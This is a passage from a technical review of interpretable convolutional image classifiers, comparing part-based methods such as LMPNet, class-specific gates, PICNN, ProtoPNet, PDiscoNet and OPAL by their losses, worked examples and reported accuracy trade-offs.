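Guo and Farrell look for keypoints, which they define as "non-repeatable local patterns" on an object. A bird's eye, beak or foot is a keypoint, but its wing or belly is a part and too large to count. They start with a ResNet-50, whose last layers usually reduce each feature map to its average before classification. LMPNet replaces this average with leaky max pooling. If $x_{\max}$ is the largest response in a map, the output is

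$$y = x_{\max} - \epsilon \sum_{\text{other positions}} x_{ij}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the main experiments. The values below are for a 7 by 7 map.

| Responses in the map | Average pooling | Max pooling | Leaky max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak of 8, zero elsewhere | 0.16 | 8 | 8 |
| Two peaks of 8, zero elsewhere | 0.33 | 8 | 7.2 |
| One peak of 8, 1 at all other positions | 1.14 | 8 | 3.2 |
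| 8 at every position | 8 | 8 | −30.4 |

Leaky max pooling greatly lowers the output of a filter that responds everywhere, as a texture filter does. A second peak lowers the output by only a tenth of that peak's height, so the immediate penalty for a filter that responds to both the head and the legs is small. The effect could still accumulate, because every update that raises the main peak also lowers the second one.

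The formula can also encourage a filter to spread its response instead of concentrating it. This happens when training has to lower the filter's output, for example because the filter supports the wrong species. In those cases, the gradient lowers the peak but raises the other active responses. The overall effect in trained networks was still to concentrate responses. Guo and Farrell measured the entropy of the feature maps and found that leaky max pooling gave the most concentrated maps and average pooling the least.

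Accuracy on the 200 bird species depended strongly on $\epsilon$.

| Pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average (ordinary ResNet-50) | 85.0 |
| Max | 86.1 |
| Leaky max, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 85.3 |
| Leaky max, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 81.4 |

With the weaker penalty, accuracy was slightly higher than in the ordinary network, but many more filters responded to seemingly random patterns. Guo and Farrell chose the stronger penalty because the network found keypoints better with it, although accuracy was 3.6 points lower. This is unusually direct evidence of a trade-off, since the networks differ only in the pooling layer. However, they judged the filters by looking at them and do not give keypoint scores for the other three networks.

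#### From filters to keypoints

For each image, Guo and Farrell keep only the filters with the strongest responses, which tend to be the most selective, rather than trying to correct filters that still respond to several patterns. They use the position of each remaining filter's peak as a keypoint proposal.

Because most proposals fall on the head, Guo and Farrell erase the area around the first keypoint from the image and train a second copy of the network on what remains, so it has to recognise the bird from the rest of its body. A clustering step then combines the proposals from both networks. It starts from the average of all proposals, repeatedly gives more weight to those near the current estimate, and outputs a keypoint. It then removes all proposals within a set distance of that keypoint and looks for the next one, up to five.

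Guo and Farrell count a predicted keypoint as correct if its distance from at least one of the bird's annotated keypoints is at most a tenth of the image's shorter side.

| Method | First keypoint | Fifth keypoint | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMPNet, removal distance 3 (chosen setting) | 96.2 | 75.4 | 86.0 |
| LMPNet, removal distance 2 | 97.5 | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| LMPNet, removal distance 1 | 96.5 | 87.6 | 91.5 |
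| Network trained with keypoint labels | 97.4 | 75.3 | 88.2 |

These scores look close to those of the network trained with labels, but the scoring rule is generous. Each bird has up to 15 annotated keypoints, and the circles around them can cover as much as 47 percent of a square image, so a point placed at random on the bird would often count as correct. The best score comes from a removal distance of 1. Guo and Farrell note that predictions can overlap at this distance, so five predictions around the same eye would all count as correct.

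The rule also does not test whether a keypoint marks the same part in different images. The first prediction could be the beak in one photograph and the tail in another, and both would count as correct. The scores show that LMPNet finds places on the bird that people also marked, but showing that a filter finds the same part across images would require location instability or a similar measure.

### What each design counts as a part

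The three designs use different units and different definitions, so their scores cannot rank them.

| Design | What represents the part | What can count as a part |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional CNN | A group of filters in one high layer | Any region to which the group responds together, including background |
| Concept Group Learning | A group of filters in any layer | Any visual concept, preferably in one compact area |
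| LMPNet | A cluster of peaks in one image | A small pattern that occurs once on the object |

LMPNet defines a part most narrowly and, at its chosen setting, loses the most accuracy relative to its own ordinary-network baseline. This fits the idea that stricter constraints reduce accuracy more, but LMPNet's task is also much harder than separating one animal from other images, and an ordinary network has more accuracy to lose on that task.

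### Agreement between filters in a group

High agreement among the filters in a group shows, by itself, only that they are redundant. Shen and colleagues argue that each filter serves as a check on the others, so their agreement makes the group's meaning more stable. This would be convincing if the filters had learned independently, but the loss trains them to agree, and the easiest way to do so is to learn the same weights. A hundred copies of one filter have a correlation of 1 and a distance $D$ of 0 whatever they respond to.

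Suppose that, in the example with four filters, filters 1 and 2 respond to both the head and the tail instead of the head alone, and the correlations stay the same. The loss is still −1.31. The compositional CNN discourages this mixture only if another group also responds to the head or the tail, because the two groups would then be more similar. In Concept Group Learning, the spatial loss penalises the mixture directly, but it would not penalise a group that responds to the head in one photograph and the tail in another.

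Shen and colleagues use groups because Fong and Vedaldi found that a network often represents a concept with several filters. But such filters are useful together because they differ. In the groups of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, for example, they covered different appearances of a part. The grouping loss works against these differences because it rewards filters for having the same feature map. Shen and colleagues reply that small differences within a group can still represent variations of the part, but they illustrate this with examples and do not measure it.

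Researchers could measure the redundancy by keeping a single filter from each group and retraining the layers that follow. In a VGG-16 with five groups, this would leave 5 of 512 feature maps. If accuracy stayed the same, the other filters in each group added nothing the classifier needed. To find out whether a group has a meaning, researchers would have to compare its regions with annotated parts, as they do for a single filter. The inconsistency scores are a step towards this, but they average over all filters, so they count a large group of near-copies as many successes or many failures, depending on whether its shared pattern matches a part.

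## Experiments that tie filters to categories

The part loss rewards a filter for responding at one place in an image and for responding to only one category. A filter that responds to a cat's head, legs and tail but to no other animal meets the second requirement without representing a single part. Several experiments have changed only the link between filters and categories, which helps to show which of the two requirements reduces accuracy.

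### The class-specific gate

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adds a matrix $G$ to the last convolutional layer during training. The matrix has a row for each of $C$ categories and a column for each of $K$ filters. The entry $G_c^k$, between 0 and 1, is the share of filter $k$'s response that passes when the image shows category $c$. The largest entry in each column is always 1, so every filter's full response passes for at least one category. Training sets the other entries, so categories can have different numbers of filters and can share filters.

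A training image can take two paths. On the standard path, the classifier receives the feature maps unchanged. On the gated path, the network first multiplies each map by the gate for the image's correct category. For example, if three filters respond to a cat with 8, 3 and 5, and their gates for cats are 1, 0 and 0.3, the gated responses are 8, 0 and 1.5. The total loss is

$$L = \text{CE}(y, \tilde y) + \lambda_1\, \text{CE}(y, \tilde y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1,\, g)$$

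where CE is the classification loss for the correct category $y$, and $\tilde y$ and $\tilde y^G$ are the predictions on the standard and gated paths. The last term is a sparsity penalty. It is zero while the sum of all gates, $\lVert G \rVert_1$, stays below a limit $g$, and grows above it. Without it, training could leave every gate open and make the two paths identical.

The gated path blocks most maps, so its gradient is much weaker than the standard path's. Liang and colleagues therefore alternate between the paths instead of adding them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, every third pass through the training images uses the gated path and updates both the gates and the network. The other passes use the standard path and update only the network.

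The finished network has no gate, since a new photograph has no label to select one, so a cat filter's response to a dog reaches the classifier in full. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* describes the method as "ensuring activations occur only for relevant samples", but this is true only of the gated path.

The gated path can also reveal the correct label to the classifier, because that label selects the gates. Suppose a cat filter and a dog filter both respond with 5 to every photograph. After gating, a cat photograph gives 5 and 0 and a dog photograph gives 0 and 5, so the classifier makes no mistakes even though neither filter responds differently to cats and dogs. The standard path prevents this because it uses the same classifier, which has learned to treat the cat filter's response as evidence of a cat. The standard path therefore classifies well only if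 that filter responds more to cats.

### Results with the gate

| Data and network | Categories | Filters in the gated layer | Ordinary accuracy | Gated accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 10 | 64 | 91.69 | 91.92 | +0.23 |
| VOC animals, ResNet-152 | 6 | 2,048 | 84.47 | 85.18 | +0.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 512 | 69.76 | 67.84 | −1.92 |

Liang and colleagues' ImageNet result does not fit their conclusion that the gate works "without sacrifice on classification accuracy". The drop on ImageNet is about 960 of 50,000 images, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, although the variation between training runs is unknown. The two gains are 23 of 10,000 test images and 12 of 1,700, so they could be due to chance.

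The VOC comparison is also uneven. Liang and colleagues froze the pretrained weights up to the second of four stages in the ordinary network, but up to the third in the gated one. The gated network therefore had fewer weights to train on only 3,644 images, which may explain its small advantage.

A mutual information score measures how closely filters follow categories. For each filter, it uses the highest mutual information between the filter's average response and any one category, then averages these values over all filters. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.160, or from about a third to about half of the maximum of 0.325. That maximum is the entropy of whether an image belongs to a given category when there are ten equally common categories.

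The published ImageNet scores, 0.551 without the gate and 0.626 with it, cannot be based on the same definition, because its maximum for a thousand equally common categories is 0.008. Liang and colleagues may have used the mutual information with the complete category label, which can reach 6.9. The increase still suggests that filters are more specific with the gate, but we can conclude little from its size.

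The score also doesn't measure where a filter responds. Later in the paper, Liang and colleagues measure how well a single filter's active region matches the outline of the whole animal. For cats, the average intersection over union rose from 0.38 to 0.47. If a head makes up a fifth of the cat, a filter that covered exactly the head would reach only 0.2, so these filters seem to cover much more than one part. Their regions are large partly because the threshold keeps the strongest 30 percent of responses. Liang and colleagues cite the interpretable CNN but compare their method only with an ordinary network.

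### Clusters of filters for each category

*PICNN*, by Guo and colleagues, replaces partly open gates with binary ones. The network learns a probability $p_{y,i}$ that filter $i$ belongs to the cluster for category $y$. For each training image of category $y$, it sets the gate of filter $i$ to 1 with probability $p_{y,i}$ and to 0 otherwise, and removes the maps whose gate is 0. The same classifier makes one prediction from all the maps and another from the remaining ones, and the loss for the second has twice the weight of the loss for the first.

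A random draw has no useful gradient, so Guo and colleagues write its result as $z_i = p_{y,i} + \eta_i$. If $p_{y,i}$ is 0.9, $\eta_i$ is 0.1 when the filter stays and −0.9 when it drops out. During training, they treat $\eta_i$ as a constant, so a change in the probability changes $z_i$ by the same amount.

Guo and colleagues also found that the label leaked into the second prediction. When they used the correct label to choose the cluster, the loss for that prediction quickly fell to zero, so they instead draw the label from the probabilities in the first prediction. These labels are often wrong early in training and become more reliable as the network improves.

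They compared the method with an ordinary ResNet-18 and retrained the gate and the compositional CNN using the same architecture. The table gives accuracy in percent. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

| Data | Categories | Ordinary | Compositional CNN | Gate | *PICNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC animals | 6 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
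| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 95.1 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5 | – | – | 72.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 61.9 | – | – | 55.5 |

With six or ten categories, accuracy was about 0.35 points higher on average with the clusters. In 22 comparisons across ten architectures, it rose in 13, fell in 8 and stayed the same in one. (Guo and colleagues report higher accuracy in 14 of 21 experiments, which does not match their tables.) Accuracy fell by 3.1 points with 100 categories and by 6.4 with 200, much larger changes than were usual with few categories.

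The compositional CNN constrains which image regions filters respond to more than which categories they represent. It lost 2.8 points of accuracy on the VOC animals and 2.4 on STL-10, where the clusters brought small gains. Its mutual information scores were also lower than the ordinary network's on all three collections. This suggests that, with few categories, constraining regions reduces accuracy more than constraining categories. The evidence is weak because the ordinary ResNet-18 scored only 78.2 percent on the VOC animals, compared with 93.0 for an ordinary MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones.

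The 83.0 percent accuracy that Guo and colleagues measured for the gate on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the 91.9 percent that Liang and colleagues reported for a smaller network. Guo and colleagues also found a lower mutual information score with the gate than for the ordinary network, whereas Liang and colleagues found a higher one. Liang and colleagues trained from scratch, while Guo and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and used a different optimiser. The gate lost less than one point on the other two collections, so the low CIFAR-10 figure probably reflects a training problem.

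On CIFAR-10, *PICNN* made the clusters more specific, raising the mutual information score from 0.191 to 0.243. Using only one cluster per image, it classified 94.8 percent of the images correctly, compared with 58.8 percent for the ordinary network. The accuracy comparison is less fair than it looks, because Guo and colleagues assigned the ordinary network's filters to clusters at random instead of choosing those that responded most to each category. And if they chose the cluster from the first prediction during testing, as they did in training, the classifier could have repeated that prediction based only on which cluster was chosen.

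### Why accuracy falls with many categories

The obvious explanation for the gate's result on ImageNet is a shortage of filters. The gated layer had about 341 filters per category for the VOC animals and 6.4 for CIFAR-10, but only about one for every two ImageNet categories. The learned gates averaged 0.0016 on ImageNet, so all 512,000 of them added up to about 820. At most that many could have been fully open, which left more than 150 categories without a fully open filter.

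Categories could have shared filters to relieve the shortage, and the sparsity penalty allowed much more sharing than occurred. On ImageNet, the limit $g$ would have let each filter serve the equivalent of 100 categories, but the gates shrank to the equivalent of 1.6 categories per filter. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how they rescale and clip the gates after each update. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from closing useful gates, and a better training procedure might recover it.

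*PICNN* provides evidence that a shortage of filters is not the only cause of the drop in accuracy. Guo and colleagues used 12.8 filters per category. If they kept this ratio for the larger datasets, the layer had 1,280 filters for CIFAR-100 and 2,560 for TinyImageNet, and accuracy still fell. A shortage of images per category doesn't explain the drop on CIFAR-100 either, because STL-10 has the same 500 training images per category and its accuracy did not fall.

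The similarity between categories may matter more. CIFAR-100 includes five kinds of tree. An ordinary filter for bark can learn from the images of all five, but a filter that serves only oaks has a fifth as many. *PICNN* also draws labels from its own predictions, which are more likely to be wrong when there are many similar categories. Guo and colleagues varied the number of filters per category only on CIFAR-10, where accuracy held up throughout. The same test on CIFAR-100 would show whether more filters help.

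#### Filters that categories share

Ordinary training produces filters that are shared between categories, which makes a network harder to control. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a filter with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. Amplifying filters associated with cats, including this one, sometimes made the network more confident that a picture showed a dog. Using only filters whose strongest category was the intended one raised the success rate of such changes from 58.9 to 76.3 percent. This selection requires no retraining, so a network can still be steered while keeping its shared filters.

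Liang and colleagues examined 20 gated networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that each category typically had about six filters to itself and that about four of the 64 filters were shared. The gated network in their main results could not share filters between categories because it was limited to one category per filter. In misclassified images, they also found similar filter responses for cars and trucks, and for ships and planes. They think shared features cause these mistakes, but the categories also look alike, so a network with separate filters might confuse them too.

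*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) assigns every filter in every learned layer to one category before training, so categories never share filters. Each category gets the same number of filters, so no category runs short, but the width of every layer grows in proportion to the number of categories. Even filters for edges, which are useful for almost any object, belong to a single category.

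### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed how strongly filters prefer one category without assigning them to particular categories. They first average a filter's response over each feature map and then over the images of each category. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these category averages and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ the mean response to the other categories, the selectivity index is

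$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A filter that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the filter responds equally to all categories and 1 if it responds to only one.

Because this index has a gradient, they could add it to the loss:

$$L = \text{CE}(y, \tilde y) - \alpha\, \overline{SI}$$

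where $\overline{SI}$ averages the index over the filters in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A positive $\alpha$ raises selectivity and a negative one lowers it. They trained 20 networks for each setting, which makes chance a much less likely explanation than in the other experiments on categories.

| Network and data | Ordinary index | When selectivity falls | When selectivity rises |
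|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Accuracy rises from 51.6 to 53.6 percent at an index of 0.22, then returns to the ordinary level at 0.12 | Accuracy falls at the smallest $\alpha$ tested, 0.1, and reaches about 25 percent at $\alpha = 5$ |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No change when the index is 2.5 times lower, about 2 points lost near zero | About 5 points lost at $\alpha = 0.7$ |
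| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5 points lost when the index is five times lower | Accuracy falls at $\alpha = 0.1$ |

A network could lower the index of single filters by moving its selectivity into combinations of filters, as a rotation does. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty became stronger, so the networks really had become less selective.

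They also looked for other reasons why raising selectivity reduced accuracy. In ResNet-20, many filters stopped responding to any image. A variant of ReLU that lets some negative response through made them all respond again, but accuracy still collapsed. Most filters also still responded to most images after accuracy had fallen.

### The gate and the selectivity term compared

The two sets of results appear to conflict on CIFAR-10. Both teams used a ResNet-20, but the gate left accuracy unchanged while the selectivity term reduced it, so the data and the architecture cannot explain the difference.

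The choice of layer may explain part of this, because the gate acts on the last convolutional layer, whereas the selectivity term acted on all of them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity in a ResNet-50 learning ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first pass through the images, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Filters near the output may therefore tolerate a category constraint better. But Leavitt and Morcos found an immediate drop in accuracy even when they raised selectivity only in the last three layers, so the choice of layer can't be the whole explanation.

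The form of the constraint is probably more important. The selectivity term does not depend on whether a filter's preference helps the classifier, and a network in which every filter preferred cats would satisfy it equally well. The gated path has its own classification loss, so it favours filters that help to identify their categories. The gate may also be weaker, since it affects only some passes through the images. Nobody has published the selectivity index of a gated network, which would allow a direct comparison.

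The evidence is more consistent when there are many categories. On reduced versions of ImageNet with 200 categories, raising the index and assigning filters to clusters each lowered accuracy.

Results from the interpretable CNN are consistent with those from other experiments with few categories. In the VGG-16 trained on six animals with the logistic loss, the part loss increased class selectivity by an amount that corresponds to a rise in the selectivity index from about 0.51 to 0.84, although Zhang and colleagues used peak responses rather than averages. The full constraint, which includes the mask, raised accuracy on the same task, so filters can strongly prefer one category without reducing accuracy when there are only six.

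The timing of a constraint also matters. Ranadive and colleagues found that strongly suppressing selectivity in the early and middle layers lowered accuracy if they began at the start of training, but had little effect if they began after the first pass. Raising selectivity in the early passes did not help. This is some evidence against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that clarifying filters early makes later learning easier, but the experiments differ because their interpretable CNN starts from pretrained weights and constrains only high layers.

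Attacks on the networks also help separate the effects of the two halves of the part constraint. Two attacks that use only a network's predictions each fooled the gated ResNet-20 in 2 percent of cases, and the ordinary one in 14 and 15 percent. According to Ranadive and colleagues, later work by Leavitt and Morcos also found that raising selectivity made networks harder to fool. The interpretable CNN, however, was easier to fool than an ordinary network. This suggests that its compact parts or its mask were the cause, although the attacks were different.

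These experiments all involve at least six categories, each of which can have its own filters, so they do not explain why the interpretable CNN lost accuracy on single animals. Training the gate on that task, with and without filters reserved for the other images, would show how much of the loss comes from tying every filter to the animal.

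## Networks with part maps and part prototypes

The constraints described so far act on filters that a network already uses for classification. Other methods leave those filters as they are and add new channels on top, each meant for one part. In a prototype network, each added channel compares the image with a stored example of a part. In a part-map network, the added channels divide the image among a few parts, and the network computes a separate description of each part.

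### ProtoPNet's prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*. Rudin, who argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, is a co-author. The network's convolutional layers, taken from a VGG, ResNet or DenseNet, turn a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with a list $z$ of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. A prototype $p$ is a learned list of the same length. At every position, the network computes the similarity

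$$\text{sim}(z,p) = \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite. The highest similarity in the grid is the prototype's score for the image.

Comparing $z$ with a prototype $p$ is almost the same as applying a 1 by 1 filter. The squared distance between them is $\lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,z\cdot p + \lVert p\rVert^2$, and $z \cdot p$ is the response of a 1 by 1 filter with weights $p$. However, a filter's response keeps growing as $z$ gets larger, while the similarity is highest when $z$ equals $p$. In Chen and colleagues' example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 with a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 with one for a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

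Each species has ten prototypes of its own, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB-200-2011. For a training image of species $y$ with prototypes $P_y$, two terms join the classification loss:

$$\text{Clst} = \min_{p \in P_y}\,\min_{z}\,\lVert z-p\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\min_{p \notin P_y}\,\min_{z}\,\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

The clustering loss, Clst, is low if at least one position in the image is close to a prototype of the right species, and the separation loss, Sep, is low if every position is far from the prototypes of all other species. If the nearest prototype of the right species is at a squared distance of 0.1 and the nearest prototype of another species is at 0.4, Clst is 0.1 and Sep is −0.4.

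Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest $z$ from a training image of its species, so that each prototype corresponds to a patch people can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move little, the replacement can lower the correct species' score only by a limited amount. Finally, training adjusts the weights that connect prototype scores to species.

Neither loss compares the prototypes of one species with each other, so all ten could represent the head. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes do tend to repeat the same concepts, and they instead find prototypes by clustering the features of a large pretrained network. The separation loss also shares the interpretable CNN's assumption that categories have no parts in common. If two kinds of sparrow have the same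 wing bars, a prototype for the wing bars raises the loss on one of them.

The patch that people see can also be smaller than the image region that affects the score. In a VGG-16, a value in the 7 by 7 grid can depend on a region 212 pixels wide, nearly the full width of the 224-pixel image, although the centre of that region affects the value most.

Chen and colleagues report that, on CUB images cropped to the birds' bounding boxes, ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes. Several ProtoPNets combined were about as accurate as some of the best networks of the time, but it isn't fair to compare a combination with a single ordinary network.

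### Whether a prototype finds the same part

Two patches can be close together in feature space but look quite different to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by misleading ProtoPNet's matching with specially crafted noise and with artefacts of JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. The resulting explanations could be incoherent. The losses above don't prevent this, because they measure distances only between features.

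*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) tests prototypes against annotated bird parts. For each prototype and image, it lists the annotated parts that fall in the image region that best matches the prototype. A prototype is consistent if the same part recurs across images, and stable if the list stays the same when the image is perturbed. Consistency and stability are both scored as percentages, and higher is better.

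Consistency directly measures whether a prototype marks the same object part across images, while location instability measures this only through distances. The consistency score still depends on the size of the marked region. A region that covers a bird's beak, forehead and crown can shift between images and still count as consistent, as long as one of the three stays inside. The usual stability test adds random noise, which is milder than noise designed to disrupt the prototype.

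*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProtoPNet has a consistency of 28.3 and a stability of 56.7 on CUB. Most of ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore fail to find one annotated part reliably.

PIP-Net, a later design, discourages overlap between prototypes by applying a softmax across all channels at each position, so that a strong response in one channel suppresses the rest. Its prototypes no longer belong to one category. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single prototype can still respond to throats and heads of different colours. The softmax keeps two channels from responding strongly at the same position, but, like the part loss, it doesn't stop one channel from responding to a throat in one image and a head in another.

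Michalski and colleagues use labels to repair such prototypes. They copy the mixed channel and its classification weights, sort its patches into two groups by hand or with a clustering program, and train each copy on one group while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They report no loss of accuracy, which is plausible because the split adds a channel and removes none. How often a prototype needs splitting depends on the backbone, the pretrained network underneath. They chose ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, because PIP-Net's prototypes scored 0.92 on it for purity, or how consistently each matches one part, compared with 0.63 on ResNet-50.

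### Part maps learned from category labels

Prototypes compete for matches but leave much of the image unexplained. *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (2020) instead assigns every position of the feature map to one of a few parts that all categories share. Each part $k$ has a learned vector $p^k$. In its simplest form, the share of position $(i,j)$ that belongs to part $k$ is

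$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_{ij} - p^k\rVert^2)}{\sum_l \exp(-\lVert z_{ij} - p^l\rVert^2)}$$

If a position has squared distances of 0.5, 2 and 3 from the vectors for head, wing and background, its shares are 77, 17 and 6 percent. The grid of shares $a^k$ is the part map. The network uses it to average the features in each region, then classifies the image from these averages. The network is trained using only category labels.

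This formula does not make a region correspond to an object part. Region grouping therefore adds a prior on how often parts occur, under which each part should be either clearly present or clearly absent in any image. The inter-category entropy in the part loss has the same purpose, but region grouping allows a part to be present in many categories.

#### The loss terms of PDiscoNet

*PDiscoNet* (2023) also learns from category labels alone and replaces the prior with four requirements.

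| Requirement | What the loss penalises |
|---|---|
| Compactness | A part map that spreads far from its centre |
| Distinctness | Two parts with similar feature descriptions |
| Equivariance | A part map that fails to move when the image is shifted, rotated or rescaled |
| Presence | A part that appears in none of the images |

The equivariance term penalises a map that always responds in the middle of the picture, a fault that the location instability metric can miss. But the term compares an image only with an altered copy of itself, so only the shared part vectors can make the maps agree across different birds.

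The presence loss prevents empty parts, but it doesn't make every part useful to the classifier. PDiscoNet also drops whole part descriptions at random during training, so the classifier cannot rely on just one. The interpretable CNN had no such safeguard, and most of the filters in its cat network represented the face.

*PDiscoNet* reports better part discovery than earlier methods with no loss of classification accuracy. Its maps follow the outlines of parts less closely than those of a method based on large-scale self-supervised training, which learns from images without labels. Any background that a part map covers is included in the description of that part.

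#### Relaxing compactness and distinctness

Like the original diamond templates, the compactness term suits a part in one piece, such as a beak, but not a part in separate pieces, such as a pair of wings. *PDiscoFormer* (2024) replaces it with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring positions in a map. If a map has two blocks of 2 by 2 positions set to 1 and all others set to 0, the average squared distance from the blocks' common centre is 4.5 when the block centres are four positions apart and 16.5 when they are eight apart. Total variation is 16 in both cases, because it depends only on the length of the border. A part can therefore have several pieces of any size, but scattered single positions still incur a large penalty.

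*PDiscoFormer* combines this with DINOv2, a transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. In its experiments with a transformer backbone, the relaxed constraint gave better parts and classification than PDiscoNet's constraint. The changes to the loss and the backbone work together because features that already group neighbouring positions by part reduce the need for a compactness term.

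The distinctness term also turned out to be too strict, because it pushes the descriptions of different parts towards a right angle even though a bird's head and wing often share a colour. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) subtract the average of all the parts' descriptions before comparing them. Suppose head, wing and tail have the descriptions (3, 1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1), where the first number is the shared colour. Any two have a cosine of 0.9 before the subtraction and −0.5 after it. The penalty uses the square of the cosine, so it falls from 0.81 to 0.25. It cannot reach zero, because descriptions that add up to zero cannot all be at right angles, but it no longer pushes the network to discard the colour.

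### OPAL: fixed prototypes on convolutional networks

Carretero and colleagues return to ordinary convolutional backbones and use neither part labels nor extra loss terms. Their method, OPAL, adds a 1 by 1 convolution with $m$ channels for each of $C$ categories. With five channels per category, CUB needs 1,000 channels. As in PIP-Net, the network applies a softmax across the channels at each position, and it keeps each channel's highest value. It then scales the resulting vector to unit length, giving the vector $s$.

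The prototypes are fixed. The ideal list for category $c$, its anchor $a_c$, has the value $1/\sqrt m$ in the category's own channels and zero elsewhere. The score for the category is the negative distance $-\lVert s - a_c\rVert$. With $m = 5$ channels per category, the cosine between $s$ and the anchor is $1/\sqrt 5$, or 0.45, if all the evidence for the category is in one channel, and 1 if the five channels share it equally. A network therefore scores higher when it finds several pieces of evidence, and the softmax makes it find them in different places.

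Without the softmax, the five channels for a CUB species peaked at only about two different positions per image on average. With it, they peaked at nearly five. Carretero and colleagues report this as a drop in collapse score from 77.3 to 1.7 percent. Two neighbouring positions on the same head count as different, so channels with separate peaks may still represent the same part.

Accuracy improved or stayed the same in 39 of 45 comparisons across nine backbones and five data sets, with an average gain of 2.94 points. Each comparison used the same backbone and training settings and averaged three runs. No other result in this literature covers so many architectures.

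The gain is partly due to weak baselines. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 72.6 percent of the CUB birds correctly, and OPAL raised this to 80.8 percent. Guo and Farrell's ordinary ResNet-50 had reached 85.0 percent on the same 200 species with a different training procedure. The ordinary ConvNeXt-Base classified 82.1 percent of the CUB birds correctly, while the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 84.2 percent, which suggests that the shared settings did not suit every network.

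The gain also seems to come mainly from the fixed anchors. Carretero and colleagues trained versions with and without each component, using ConvNeXt-Tiny.

| Version | CUB | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| Softmax, no anchors, average pooling | 73.7 | 70.5 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 95.0 |
| Anchors, no softmax, average pooling | 85.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 85.8 | 96.3 |
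| Anchors, softmax and max pooling (OPAL) | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

All versions except the ordinary network include the added convolution. The anchors alone account for most of the improvement, possibly partly because of the loss. The distance between $s$ and an anchor lies between 0 and $\sqrt 2$, so with 200 species, the published formula gives the right species a probability of only 2 percent even for a perfect match. Training therefore keeps adjusting the network on images it already classifies correctly, whereas training with an ordinary loss almost stops doing so. This could act as regularisation unrelated to parts.

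The last two rows are more informative about the part constraint because they differ only in the softmax and the max pooling, which localise the evidence. Together, these raised accuracy on three data sets and lowered it on two, for an average gain of 0.3 points, so localising the evidence caused no measurable overall loss of accuracy here once the anchors were in place. On CUB, they also raised consistency from 40.3 to 50.5 and stability from 65.1 to 75.9.

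OPAL gives each category its own channels, as Liang and colleagues' gate tends to do, yet its ImageNet accuracy was 76.1 percent, only 0.6 points below the ordinary network's. It avoids the shortage of filters by adding channels. With five channels for each of a thousand categories, the layer needs 5,000 channels, or about 3.8 million weights on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### DisParQ: concepts on a frozen backbone

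OPAL retrains its backbone. *DisParQ*, by Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), leaves a DINOv2 transformer unchanged and trains a bottleneck on top of it, without category labels, part labels or text. The bottleneck replaces the image with a list of discrete choices:

- It compares the features at each position with 1,024 learned concept vectors, selects the 16 concepts that fit the image best, and assigns every position to exactly one of them.
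- For each selected concept, it averages the features in the region and subtracts the concept vector. It then rounds the remainder to an entry in a learned codebook. This entry, the attribute, records how the part looks in this image, such as the type of wheel.
- A small transformer receives only the concepts, their positions and their attributes, and has to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the whole image.

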